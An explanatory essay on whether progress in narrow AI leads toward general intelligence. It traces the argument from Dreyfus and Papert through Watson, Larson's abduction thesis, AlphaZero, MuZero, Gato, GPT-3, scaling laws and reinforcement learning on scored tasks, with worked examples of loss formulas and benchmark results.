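This is a good reply to Dreyfus's claim that research had stagnated, but it doesn't show that chess leads to general intelligence. The monkey and the Wright brothers are only analogies, and which one fits depends on the goal. An aeroplane can't reach the moon either, however much engineers improve it. Greenblatt's program was clearly a step towards better chess programs, and perhaps towards better programming, but that doesn't show it was a step towards a machine that can talk about winter's days.

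Papert partly agreed. He wrote that a program which does just one thing well is not intelligent. He believed intelligence came from a large body of knowledge and operations on it, so an intelligent system would have to be big. He thought the main obstacles were the cost of such a system, the shortage of talented people to build it, and gaps in theory. He also thought it perverse to draw general conclusions from the failures of very small experiments. But if the experiments were too small for their failures to show much about general intelligence, their successes can't have shown much about it either.

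The disagreement continued in Dreyfus (1972), *What Computers Can't Do*. Anthony Oettinger, a Harvard computer scientist, observed in the preface that Dreyfus took slow progress as a sign of insurmountable barriers. An optimist could instead attribute it to problems that are very hard but solvable, so slow progress can't settle the matter. Dreyfus's position was also narrower than the title suggests. He saw no reason in principle why people couldn't build an artificial agent with a body, provided its components were sufficiently like those of a human being, but he doubted that a digital computer would suffice.

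### Was GPT-3 a step?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to the way Mitchell treated all her examples alike, from a chess machine to a language model. He agreed that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited practice data, such as the video game StarCraft, and tasks with very little. But he thought it misguided to say that GPT-3 wasn't a step towards general intelligence, because it could pick up a task from a few examples in the text it received, an ability called few-shot learning.

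Ngo's reply is convincing about GPT-3, but Mitchell's point about Deep Blue still stands. Deep Blue's skill at chess didn't help it do a second task. GPT-3 could attempt tasks for which nobody had specifically trained it, and the ability to take on new tasks is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence. GPT-3's success was therefore evidence of progress towards general intelligence in a way that Deep Blue's was not, though it doesn't prove that larger models of the same kind will get all the way there. Whether a system is a "first step" depends on what it can do beyond its original job.

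### Watson goes to hospital

IBM's Watson is a useful test of such a claim because IBM took it from one field to another. In February 2011, Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the most successful champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. According to Mitchell, IBM described the system as "a first step into cognitive systems, a new era of computing". The company then promoted Watson for use in medicine.

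Watson's success looked more general than Deep Blue's because the quiz covered history, science, literature and popular culture, and its clues often contained puns and indirect hints. Watson searched a large store of text for possible answers, then scored the evidence for each one by many separate methods. It combined the scores, using weights it had learned from old quiz questions, to estimate how likely each answer was to be right. If the best estimate was high enough, Watson pressed the buzzer.

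This method relied on features of the quiz that a hospital doesn't share. A *Jeopardy!* clue normally has one short correct answer, which is probably written down somewhere, and there was an archive of thousands of past clues with their answers. A doctor choosing a cancer treatment works from a patient's record that may be incomplete or full of abbreviations. Specialists may disagree about the best treatment, and nobody can look up the correct one.

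The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston began working with IBM in 2012 on a system to advise cancer doctors. The center put the project on hold in 2016, after spending about $62 million, and the system had not gone beyond pilot tests. In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell the data and software of its Watson Health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners.

Watson's quiz victory was a poor guide to what would happen at MD Anderson, but the failure there does not prove that its methods were useless in medicine. The hospital changed its medical records system during the project, and the Watson tool was not ready to work with the new one. University auditors examined the contracts and spending but did not assess the quality of the software.

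IBM made the move to medicine sound easier than it was. Mitchell quotes an executive who claimed that Watson could "read all of the health-care texts in the world in seconds". Watson could search a text and score phrases in it, which is a much smaller achievement than understanding what the text implies for a particular patient. If it had read the texts as a doctor does, it would have been well on the way to giving medical advice.

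### Larson's missing kind of inference

The computer scientist Erik Larson goes further than Mitchell, arguing in his 2021 book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* that success in narrow AI brings general intelligence no closer. In a passage quoted in TechTalks' *Abductive inference*, he writes that researchers who apply narrow methods with faster computers and more data are just "picking the low-hanging fruit".

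His reason is that general intelligence depends on *abduction*, which means inferring a plausible explanation for something. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished it from deduction and induction in the nineteenth century. TechTalks illustrates it with a person who steps outside and finds the street wet. She could deduce that rain would have wet the pavement too. She might know by induction from past mornings that wet streets usually follow rain. But the sun is shining, the pavement is dry and a road-washing tanker is parked nearby, so she uses abduction to guess that the tanker wet the street.

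The New Atlantis' *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, another review of the book, gives some of Larson's grander examples of abduction. Copernicus proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun before there was much evidence for it, and Edgar Allan Poe's detective Dupin works out that an orangutan committed two murders. Like Peirce, Larson believes that people also make abductions all the time in everyday life, such as when they follow a story, hold a conversation or recognise a flower.

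Larson argues that AI researchers have built systems on only two kinds of inference. Older programs used deduction from hand-written rules, and machine learning uses induction from data. He told TechTalks that no combination of the two can produce abduction, because the three kinds of inference are formally distinct. Nobody knows how to program abduction directly, so he concludes that the field needs a new theory before it can make real progress. The New Atlantis reports that he calls general AI a "scientific unknown", and he doesn't claim that it is impossible.

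If Larson is right, winning at games should be very weak evidence of progress toward general intelligence. A game has fixed rules and a goal set in advance, while a busy street has neither. He denies that a Manhattan street is just a scaled-up version of Go. His argument resembles the first-step argument, but he also identifies a specific obstacle and gives a reason why present methods can't overcome it.

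Larson's theory can also be tested. The reviewer at TechTalks includes "holding basic conversations" among the abilities that the technologies behind narrow AI do not address, and The New Atlantis confirms that Larson considers abduction necessary for fruitful conversation. If so, a system that learned only from data should not be able to hold one. ChatGPT and similar products do hold basic conversations, and on Larson's classification the training of their language models is all induction. Either basic conversation doesn't require abduction, or training by induction can produce a system that performs abduction.

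The second possibility exposes a gap in Larson's argument. He may be right that the three kinds of inference are logically distinct, but how a network is trained is different from what it does after training. Engineers can train a network on examples of addition until it gives correct answers to new sums, although the rules of addition are deductive. Peirce's distinction doesn't rule out training a network that proposes good explanations. Experiments are needed to find out whether any particular model does so, and how well.

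Larson also told TechTalks that a data-driven system can make an inference only if the inference is, in effect, already in the data. This limit matters less when the data include much of what people have written. Detective stories, medical case reports and car repair forums give a model trained on them many examples of people inferring causes from clues.

A defender of Larson can still reply that conversation was the wrong test, because a model may be able to chat by reusing explanations that people have already written down. The proper test would then be a new puzzle whose explanation appears nowhere in the model's training data. That is a reasonable demand, but a defender who makes it gives up the claim that ordinary conversation requires the missing ability, which was a large part of what made the theory important.

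Larson's defender can argue more convincingly that a language model is not a narrow system. ChatGPT's ability to converse doesn't show that a better Go program or image classifier would have led to conversation. It also doesn't show whether a machine can do simple household chores, which TechTalks lists beside conversation. Larson's criticism of narrow applications could therefore still be right. His broader claim is harder to defend, because he called the scaling up of data-driven AI "fundamentally flawed as a model for intelligence", and engineers achieved basic conversation that way without a theory of abduction.

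### A difference in kind, or a change of aim

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term AGI, offered a more modest hypothesis in 2014. His "core AGI hypothesis" is that building a system with broad scope and a strong ability to generalise differs in kind from building a narrow one. It doesn't assume that machines lack a particular form of inference, so machines that can hold a conversation don't refute it. Someone who accepts the hypothesis can still think that narrow research produces useful parts for a general system, but not that improving a narrow system is enough to produce a general one.

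It is hard to say what would count as evidence against Goertzel's hypothesis. A critic might cite language models, which are trained on the single task of predicting text but can do many things. A supporter could answer that text covers almost every human subject, so the project was broad from the start. Unless supporters say in advance what makes a project broad, they can relabel any narrow project as broad once it produces a general system.

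Even useful narrow work can also hold back general AI if it leaves too few researchers working on the general problem. In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) recalled that the field began with the aim of giving programs the general problem-solving abilities of humans. Its emphasis then moved to what he called "performance programs", which were highly competent in one limited area. Larson makes a similar complaint about large technology companies, which he thinks favour profitable applications of the data they already own over new ideas.

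Nilsson believed in 1995 that the field was about to return to its original goal. He was early, since by Mitchell's account the machine learning of the 1990s and 2000s aimed at specific tasks rather than general intelligence. He also expected general programs to use specialised ones as tools, much as people do. On this view, a chess program could be useful to a general intelligence without becoming one.

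## From one program per task to one model for many

When developers build a new AI system, they may carry over only their experience from the last one, reuse its learning method and train from scratch, or keep its trained weights. The reusable part has grown a great deal since the 1990s. Almost none of Deep Blue could be reused, whereas a large language model can take on a new task without any change to its weights.

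### Deep Blue and the racing flies

Deep Blue combined a search through future moves with a formula for scoring positions, the design that Shannon had described in 1950. The search needs shortcuts because the number of possible move sequences grows so quickly. The most important shortcut, alpha-beta pruning, works on Shannon's example. Suppose the program is playing White and finds that the first move it considers leads to a score of +1 after Black's best reply. It then turns to the second move, and the first reply it examines leads to −7. The program can skip Black's other replies without affecting its choice, because this reply already makes the second move worse than the first.

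The rest of the design was mostly chess knowledge. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes this knowledge in Stockfish, a champion chess program of 2016. Stockfish's structure is very similar to Deep Blue's, according to the paper. Its scoring formula adds up points for features of a position, as Shannon's did, but includes more features, such as trapped pieces and the safety of the king. Experts chose the features, and programmers tuned the points partly by hand and partly automatically. The total can mislead in the middle of an exchange. If White's queen has just taken a protected pawn, White appears to be a pawn up, although Black is about to take the queen. The program therefore plays out such captures before it applies the formula.

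Little of this was useful even in other board games. Pawn structure, for example, means nothing in Go. Alpha-beta search did carry over to shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, but the strongest shogi programs needed many adaptations specific to that game.

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, thought chess programmers had also thrown away ideas that might have been useful elsewhere. In *AI as Sport*, a book review published in *Science* the month after Deep Blue's victory, McCarthy (1997) recalled the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod's remark that chess was the Drosophila of AI. Drosophila is the fruit fly that geneticists breed to study heredity. McCarthy imagined geneticists who had spent the years since 1910 breeding flies to race. They would have learned some science, he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

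McCarthy named three things that human players do and that programs would need for problems harder than chess:

- People consider only the more promising moves. Early programs did this too, but they sometimes discarded good moves. Around 1969 programmers began to rely on computers fast enough to examine all 40 or so moves in a position.
- People notice that a move resembles one that has already failed in a similar position. An early Soviet program could do this, but later programs spent most of their time rejecting the same moves millions of times.
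- People divide a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, analyse each part and then consider how they interact. The chess programs of 1997 treated every position as a whole.

He illustrated the last point with chess on an 8-by-32 board. He thought people would play it almost as well as ordinary chess, while existing programs would not be able to search deeply. He wanted tournaments to severely limit computation so that programmers would have to go back to such methods. In a footnote he conceded that Deep Blue did discard some moves deep in its search without examining them.

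McCarthy also expected computers to struggle at Go, where a player may have up to 361 moves to choose from. He thought a program would have to divide the board into parts, and that nobody knew how to make computers do this well. He was right that examining every move would not be enough. But the programs that eventually won at Go learned which moves were worth considering, without anyone writing instructions for dividing up the board.

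### From AlphaGo to MuZero, a method that travels

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Experts had expected to wait at least another ten years for a program of grandmaster strength, according to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020). AlphaGo combined neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples promising lines of play instead of examining them all. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go entirely from games against itself.

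Silver and colleagues then took out the parts that were specific to Go and called the result AlphaZero. AlphaGo Zero had used the fact that a Go position keeps its value when someone rotates the board, for example. That fails in chess, where pawns only move forward. AlphaZero starts with random weights and repeats a loop:

1. The network receives a position and produces a probability for each possible move, together with a value between −1 and +1 that predicts the result of the game.
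2. The program searches ahead from the position. It favours moves that have a high probability and a high value, and moves that it has rarely tried. The number of visits to each move gives a new and usually better set of probabilities.
3. The program uses those probabilities to choose moves for both sides until the game ends. A win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.
4. An algorithm adjusts the weights to bring the network's outputs closer to the results of the search and of the game. The next game uses the adjusted weights.

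The adjustment makes the following loss smaller:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) ln *p*(*a*) + *c*‖θ‖²

Here *z* is the actual result and *v* is the predicted one. The sum is over the possible moves *a*, where π(*a*) is the move's probability from the search and *p*(*a*) is its probability from the network. The last term penalizes large weights θ, and *c* sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose that *v* was 0.2 and the player went on to win. The first term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64, and a prediction of 0.8 would have reduced it to 0.04. Suppose also that there were two possible moves, and that the network gave them equal probabilities while the search gave them 80% and 20%. The second term is then about 0.69, and it falls to about 0.50 if the network's probabilities match those of the search. The network can improve without a human teacher because searching ahead usually gives better moves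 than the network does alone, so it can learn by copying the search.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and Elmo, a champion shogi program, in under two. It had a great deal of hardware, including 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the games. The fully trained versions then played matches of 100 games:

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
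| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days of training | 60 | – | 40 |

The Go result is weaker than it looks, since DeepMind ultimately trained AlphaGo Zero for far longer than three days. The chess result is more striking because AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. This bears on McCarthy's complaint because AlphaZero marked a return to selective search, this time with a program that learned what to select.

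Silver and colleagues used the same network design and almost the same settings for all three games, but they trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each, so practice at chess did not reduce the practice needed for shogi. They also had to supply the rules of each game, which the program needed to search ahead.

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, removed that last requirement with a program called MuZero. One part of its network turns observations into a list of numbers, the hidden state. A second part takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. A third part predicts good moves and the eventual outcome from any hidden state. MuZero can therefore search ahead through hidden states without being given the rules. The hidden state doesn't have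 to contain a picture of the board, because the network is trained only to predict moves, outcomes and rewards accurately.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. The same method worked on 57 Atari video games, where chess-style planning had done poorly. On a scale where 100% is the score of human testers, its median score was 2,041%, and it beat the previous best program on 42 of the games. Planning helped less in the Atari games than in Go, perhaps because the learned predictions were less accurate.

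DeepMind went from a Go program to a method for board games and video games in under four years. This supports Papert's view that builders can carry an idea from one narrow system to the next. It is weaker evidence that machines can learn new tasks as people do. A version of MuZero designed to need less practice still used 200 million frames per Atari game. That is about 39 days of nonstop play at the console's 60 frames a second, and the program had to start from scratch on the next game. This is very inefficient by Chollet's measure, which counts the practice needed to acquire a skill.

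### Gato, one set of weights for 604 tasks

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes using the same network design for many tasks from using the same weights. The system it describes, Gato, used the same 1.2 billion weights for everything. DeepMind trained it on 604 tasks, and it could play Atari games, caption images, hold a rudimentary conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm.

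Gato handles such different tasks by turning them all into sequences of *tokens*, small units that the network processes and predicts. A token may stand for a piece of a word or a button press. For a robot's joint, the developers divided the range of possible values into 1,024 steps and gave each step its own token. They cut images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. They then trained Gato to predict the next token wherever it belonged to a text or an action. To operate a robot, Gato predicts the tokens of the next action, the software converts them into a movement, and the camera's new images are added to the sequence. A demonstration at the start of the sequence shows which task to do.

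Most of Gato's training data came from narrow systems. For the simulated tasks, Reed and colleagues recorded specialist programs that had each learned one environment by reinforcement learning, and kept mainly the more successful attempts. Gato learned to imitate these attempts, so narrow AI did contribute to a broader system. The drawback is that someone first had to produce a competent specialist for each environment.

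On more than 450 tasks, Gato scored at least halfway between random play and the specialist. It reached the average human score on 23 Atari games. A network of the same size that Reed and colleagues trained on Atari alone did so on 44 of 51 games. They expected a larger Gato to do better, but had kept it small so that it could control a robot in real time. The comparison doesn't prove that the tasks interfered with each other, because Atari games made up only about a fifth of Gato's training.

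A better test of transfer is whether training on some tasks makes another easier to learn. Reed and colleagues withheld four tasks and trained smaller versions of Gato on different mixtures of the remaining data. They fine-tuned each version on a limited number of demonstrations of a withheld task and compared it with a network that started from random weights.

| Withheld task | Effect of the earlier training |
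|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a simulated cart | Training on everything worked best, followed by training on similar control tasks. Text and images alone gave no benefit. |
| An assembly task in a simulated robotics suite | Training on everything was slightly better than similar tasks alone. Text and images alone made the result worse. |
| Collecting apples in a simulated 3D world | Training in the same simulated world was already enough. Text and images alone also helped. |
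| Boxing on the Atari | No earlier training helped, and random weights seemed to work best. |

Transfer was strongest between tasks that resembled each other. The scenes in the apple task look fairly natural, so training on photographs may have helped, while Atari boxing looks like nothing else in the data. The drop in performance on the assembly task is an example of negative transfer, in which training on other data makes a model worse at a task.

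Gato's largest reported gain was on a task closely related to one in its training. It had learned to stack red blocks on blue ones, and Reed and colleagues fine-tuned it to stack blue on green, using 500 demonstrations on the real robot and some simulated ones. It succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 0.5% for a network trained from scratch. One set of weights can therefore hold many skills, and some of these make a related skill much easier to learn. But training on 604 tasks didn't give Gato a general ability to learn new ones.

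### Why predicting text takes many skills

Collecting tasks one at a time, as DeepMind did for Gato, is slow. Radford, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI had faced the same problem with language in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. The two most ambitious earlier attempts to train one system on many language tasks had used 10 and 17 dataset-goal pairs. The team suspected that good results might need hundreds or thousands of pairs, which would be very hard to create by hand.

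They looked for the tasks in ordinary text instead. A system that can do several jobs has to estimate the probability of an output given both an input and a task, and a sentence can specify the task, the input and the output. A web page that quotes a French saying and then gives its English meaning contains a translation exercise with its answer, although nobody wrote it as an exercise. Other pages similarly contain a program after a description of what it should do, the next line of a proof, or the conclusion of an argument.

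The training objective takes no account of these differences. For a text made of the pieces *s*₁, *s*₂, … *s*ₙ, the average loss is

*L* = −(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*(*s*ᵢ | *s*₁, …, *s*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to piece *i*, given all the pieces before it. Gato's loss has the same form, and its pieces include button presses and joint movements.

On one of the web pages that Radford and colleagues found, a man named Burr complains about the word "perfume" and says it is somewhat better in French: "parfum". Suppose two models each get a penalty of 2 on each of ten other words in this text. The first model knows no French and gives "parfum" a probability of 0.001, for a penalty of 6.9. The second knows some French and gives it a probability of 0.5, for a penalty of 0.7. The average penalty, or loss, over the eleven words is 2.45 for the first model and 1.88 for the second.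 Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, so here it moves them towards some knowledge of French.

The same applies to Turing's sum. The total of 34957 and 70764 is 105721, and a model can reliably predict those digits on a page only by remembering that sum or by adding. Remembering works for famous quotations but badly for sums and for sentences that nobody has written before, because there are far too many of them to store. A network with a limited number of weights can therefore often lower its loss further by learning a procedure than by memorising examples.

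Radford and colleagues gave a stricter version of the argument. Supervised training on translation uses the same loss as language modelling, but computes it only on the words of the translation. A model that predicted every part of the text as well as possible would therefore also predict the translation as well as possible. This holds for a perfect predictor, but no real model is one. In small experiments, large enough models learned several tasks this way, though much more slowly than with direct supervision.

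Another reason for caution is that these models are trained to predict what people write, and people write wrong sums and bad arguments. Turing's witness wrongly gave 105621 as the answer to an addition, and a model that predicts human text well should sometimes produce such a mistake. Developers use further training to push a model towards correct answers.

### Learning a task from the prompt

To test the idea, Radford and colleagues collected about eight million web documents from links that had received at least modest approval from users of the discussion site Reddit. Their largest model, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion weights. For a reading test called CoQA, they gave it a passage followed by questions and scored the text it produced as a continuation. It scored 55 on a scale of 0 to 100 that measures how far an answer overlaps with the correct one. That equalled or beat three of four comparison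 systems, without using any of the test's more than 127,000 training examples.

The result was promising but not yet useful. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, noted that a score of 55 was more than 35 points behind the best systems by then, and that the same approach had answered only 4% of questions correctly on another test. They built GPT-3 in a similar way, with 175 billion weights and more varied training text.

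Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 with only an instruction, with an instruction and one worked example, and with as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100. For translation, an examiner might type several English sentences, each followed by its French version, and then one more English sentence. The model continues the text, and the most likely continuation is a French sentence. During this process, called *in-context learning*, the model's weights don't change, and the examples affect the answer only because they are part of the text from which the model predicts.

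On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with many. The last figure matched or beat the best results from systems fine-tuned for the test that also had no documents to consult. On CoQA, GPT-3 scored between 81.5 and 85. It could also unscramble words, do arithmetic with three-digit numbers, and use an invented word in a sentence after reading its definition. Larger models gained more from examples than smaller ones did.

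Some of these scores could have come from test questions that were already on the web. Brown and colleagues looked for such questions and concluded that they made little difference on most tests. They flagged or left out the few results that looked doubtful.

In-context learning removed much of the work that AlphaZero and Gato needed for a new task. Someone who wants GPT-3 to sort complaints by topic can write a few examples in the prompt in a minute instead of collecting thousands and training a network. This is the strongest sense in which a model trained for one narrow objective became general.

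Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the examples in its prompt or recognises one from its training. The difference matters for definitions of AGI that require a system to learn unfamiliar tasks. GPT-3 also retained nothing between uses. It could process about 2,000 tokens at a time, and the examples stopped affecting its output once they were no longer in that text.

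### What a scaling law predicts

Brown and colleagues had a reason to expect that a model more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2 would be worth its cost. Earlier work had found that the loss falls smoothly as models grow. A formula for such a trend is called a *scaling law*. In a simple version, the loss depends only on the number of weights:

*L*(*N*) = *L*₁ × (*N* / *N*₁)^−α

*N* is the number of weights in the model, and *L*(*N*) is its average loss on text outside its training data. *N*₁ and *L*₁ are the size and loss of a model that developers have already measured. The exponent α describes how quickly the loss falls as the model grows. Fuller versions also include the amount of training text and a constant for the loss that no model could remove, since nobody can predict every word a person will choose.

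The four models that Radford and colleagues trained make a small example. On a test set of Wikipedia articles, their losses per word were 3.62, 3.27, 3.09 and 2.86, after conversion from the related measure in the paper. A curve through the smallest and largest models has an exponent of about 0.092, and it comes close to the two in between:

| Weights | Measured loss | Loss on the curve |
|---|---|---|
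| 117 million | 3.62 | 3.62 |
| 345 million | 3.27 | 3.28 |
| 762 million | 3.09 | 3.05 |
| 1,542 million | 2.86 | 2.86 |

On this curve, a model with ten times as many weights has about 19% less loss, and halving the loss would take about 1,900 times as many weights. The exact numbers aren't reliable, because the curve is based on only four models and one test set. But it shows why a smooth trend appeals to a company deciding whether to pay for a larger model, and why each improvement costs more than the last.

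A scaling law predicts a model's average loss over every word, but not which abilities a larger model will have. Most words don't test any particular ability, so a model can gain an important one with almost no visible effect on the curve. Suppose one word in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and a new model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 where the old one gave it 0.1. The loss on those words falls by 2.2, but the average loss falls by only 0.0022.

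A lower loss doesn't always bring a higher score on a task. In a test that asks for the missing common noun in a passage from a children's book, the four models had accuracies of 87.65%, 92.35%, 93.45% and 93.30%. The last model scored slightly lower than the third, although it was larger and had a lower loss. GPT-3 still did badly on some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from another, even though it scored high on many other tests.

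The formula also doesn't predict how reliable an ability will be. Even in its best result on TriviaQA, GPT-3 got nearly three in ten questions wrong. If a model gets each step of a job right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a hundred steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. That figure is more informative than the average loss for someone who wants a machine to do a person's work. Extending the curve to AGI requires a separate argument that connects the loss to the full range of human abilities.

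### Whether more of the same will be enough

Many researchers doubt that scaling up current approaches will produce AGI. In a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought this unlikely or very unlikely. Someone who shares this doubt could still expect AGI soon by another route.

Demis Hassabis took roughly that position at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, where he and the AI researcher Yann LeCun both rejected the claim that existing language models were about to match people. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Hassabis called today's systems "nowhere near" AGI, but put the chance of reaching it within the decade at 50%. He thought one or two more breakthroughs might be necessary. The gaps he listed were learning from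 a few examples, learning continuously, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. His standard for AGI was high, requiring all human cognitive abilities, including those of the greatest scientists and artists.

Two of these gaps are visible in GPT-3's design. Its weights stayed fixed after training, so it couldn't learn continuously, and it had no memory beyond the text in its context window. A larger model with the same design would have the same limits. Learning from a few examples is harder to judge, because in-context learning looks like a partial solution, and Brown and colleagues found that it improved with model size.

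LeCun went further and said that training language models would never produce human-level intelligence. He thought they had succeeded because "language is easy", and that people still lack domestic robots because the physical world is hard. He thought a system needed a *world model*, which predicts the consequences of its actions, and he could not imagine building agents without one. MuZero learned to predict the results of its moves and used those predictions to plan, which shows on a small scale what such a model can do. But it did so in games, where it could practise millions of times at no risk.

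Others at Davos disagreed. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, predicted that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and do Nobel-quality science in several fields within two years. Everyone in this argument had a commercial interest. Anthropic sells language models, Hassabis leads a competitor, and LeCun had just founded a company to build world models.

Models have improved a lot since then, especially in mathematics and long programming jobs. By September 2026, the greater autonomy of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had revived the debate about AGI, Business Standard reported. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar interactive puzzles, had also risen steeply since March. These gains count against LeCun's claim about agents. Agents built on language models now do long jobs on a computer, so either the models predict consequences well enough for that work or an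 agent can manage by acting and checking the results. The gains don't settle his point about the physical world, because files and commands are much closer to text than physical objects are.

The gains are harder to compare with the AAAI survey. Developers made their models larger, but they also trained them by reinforcement learning on automatically scored tasks and gave them tools and more time for each problem. A respondent who had doubted scaling in 2025 could call those additions new approaches, while an optimist could call them part of the same approach, and the survey's wording allows either reading.

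## Training on many separate tasks

Many recent gains in language models have come from training on tasks that software can score. A laboratory that wants its model to build better financial spreadsheets can give it thousands of spreadsheet tasks and reward the attempts that succeed. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2025), wrote that this kind of reinforcement learning became the major new stage of training in 2025. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of improvement therefore came from later training alone.

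Each of these tasks is narrow, but training on many of them could produce a general system if skill gained in one carried over to others. The laboratory would then not have to cover every job. Otherwise, someone has to build practice material for each skill the laboratory wants its model to have.

### How a training environment works

A training environment gives the model a task, the means to attempt it and an automatic score. For spreadsheets, it might contain a workbook, a request and a program that checks the finished cells. For browsing, it might contain an imitation online shop and a program that checks what the model put in the basket. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that build such environments.

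Mathematics and programming are the easiest subjects to score. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Guru, a collection of 92,000 scored problems. For maths problems, a program compares the model's final answer with the correct one. For programming problems, it runs the model's code, which must pass every test to earn the point. Science answers vary more in wording, so a small language model judges whether they agree with a reference answer.

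Training then repeats a loop:

1. The model attempts the same problem several times, 16 in this case, with some randomness so that the attempts differ.
2. The checker gives each attempt a 1 or a 0.
3. An algorithm compares each score with the average of the group. If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so the successes are 0.75 above it and the failures are 0.25 below.
4. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the text of the above-average attempts more likely and the text of the others less likely.

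The last step is crude because an attempt may include a pointless detour and still reach the right answer, in which case the detour gets the same credit as the rest of the attempt.

The model also learns nothing from a problem if all 16 attempts get the same score, since none is better than average. Cheng and colleagues therefore dropped a problem if a weak model solved it at least 15 times out of 16, or if a much stronger model never solved it.

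### At most one bit

Information theory gives a limit on how much a pass-or-fail score can convey. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, the average information in one score, measured in bits, is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

When *p* is 0.5, the result is as uncertain as a coin toss and conveys one bit, the maximum. When *p* is 0.01, a success conveys 6.64 bits because it is unlikely, but 99 attempts in 100 fail, and each failure conveys only 0.0145 bits. The average is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.08 bits per attempt.

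| Success rate | Average information per score | Chance that 16 attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | under 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 19% |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 85% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 98% |

Pretraining conveys far more information per token than a pass-or-fail score. If a model gave the correct next token a probability of 0.25, seeing that token conveys two bits, so a million such tokens convey two million bits. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, makes the comparison for a task that takes a person about an hour and a half. Its rough guess is that OpenAI's o3 generates around a million tokens on such a task, so a pass-or-fail score would convey less than one bit per million tokens.

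Yet this training works quickly. Millidge (2026), in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, points out that a model can go from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly in a few hundred to a few thousand steps, and that ten steps are often enough for a strong gain. His explanation, which he calls speculative, is that the few bits this training provides all concern success at the task, whereas most of the bits in pretraining concern things like which of two synonyms an author chose. In support, he observes that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts word by word works less well than rewarding it for them, although imitation provides much more information.

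On this account, reinforcement learning makes a small, precise change to a model that can almost do the task already, and could not teach a model English from scratch. AlphaZero and the Atari programs did start from scratch, which would explain why they needed so much practice. Millidge also expects the gains to be uneven, because the training rewards only some tasks. Researchers would need experiments to find out whether it improves the others too.

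### From mathematics to everything else

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 openly available models trained to reason. Most of those that were good at mathematics had not improved correspondingly in other subjects. But the models differed in many ways besides their training in mathematics, so the team also ran a controlled experiment.

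They trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems by different methods. One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning, which here meant imitating worked solutions from a larger model. Another learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer. The table gives their percentage scores on some of the tests.

| Test | Before training | After imitating solutions | After reinforcement learning |
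|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

Both methods taught mathematics about equally well, but imitation damaged several other abilities and reinforcement learning didn't. The 11-point gain in programming is the best evidence here that practice in one subject can help another.

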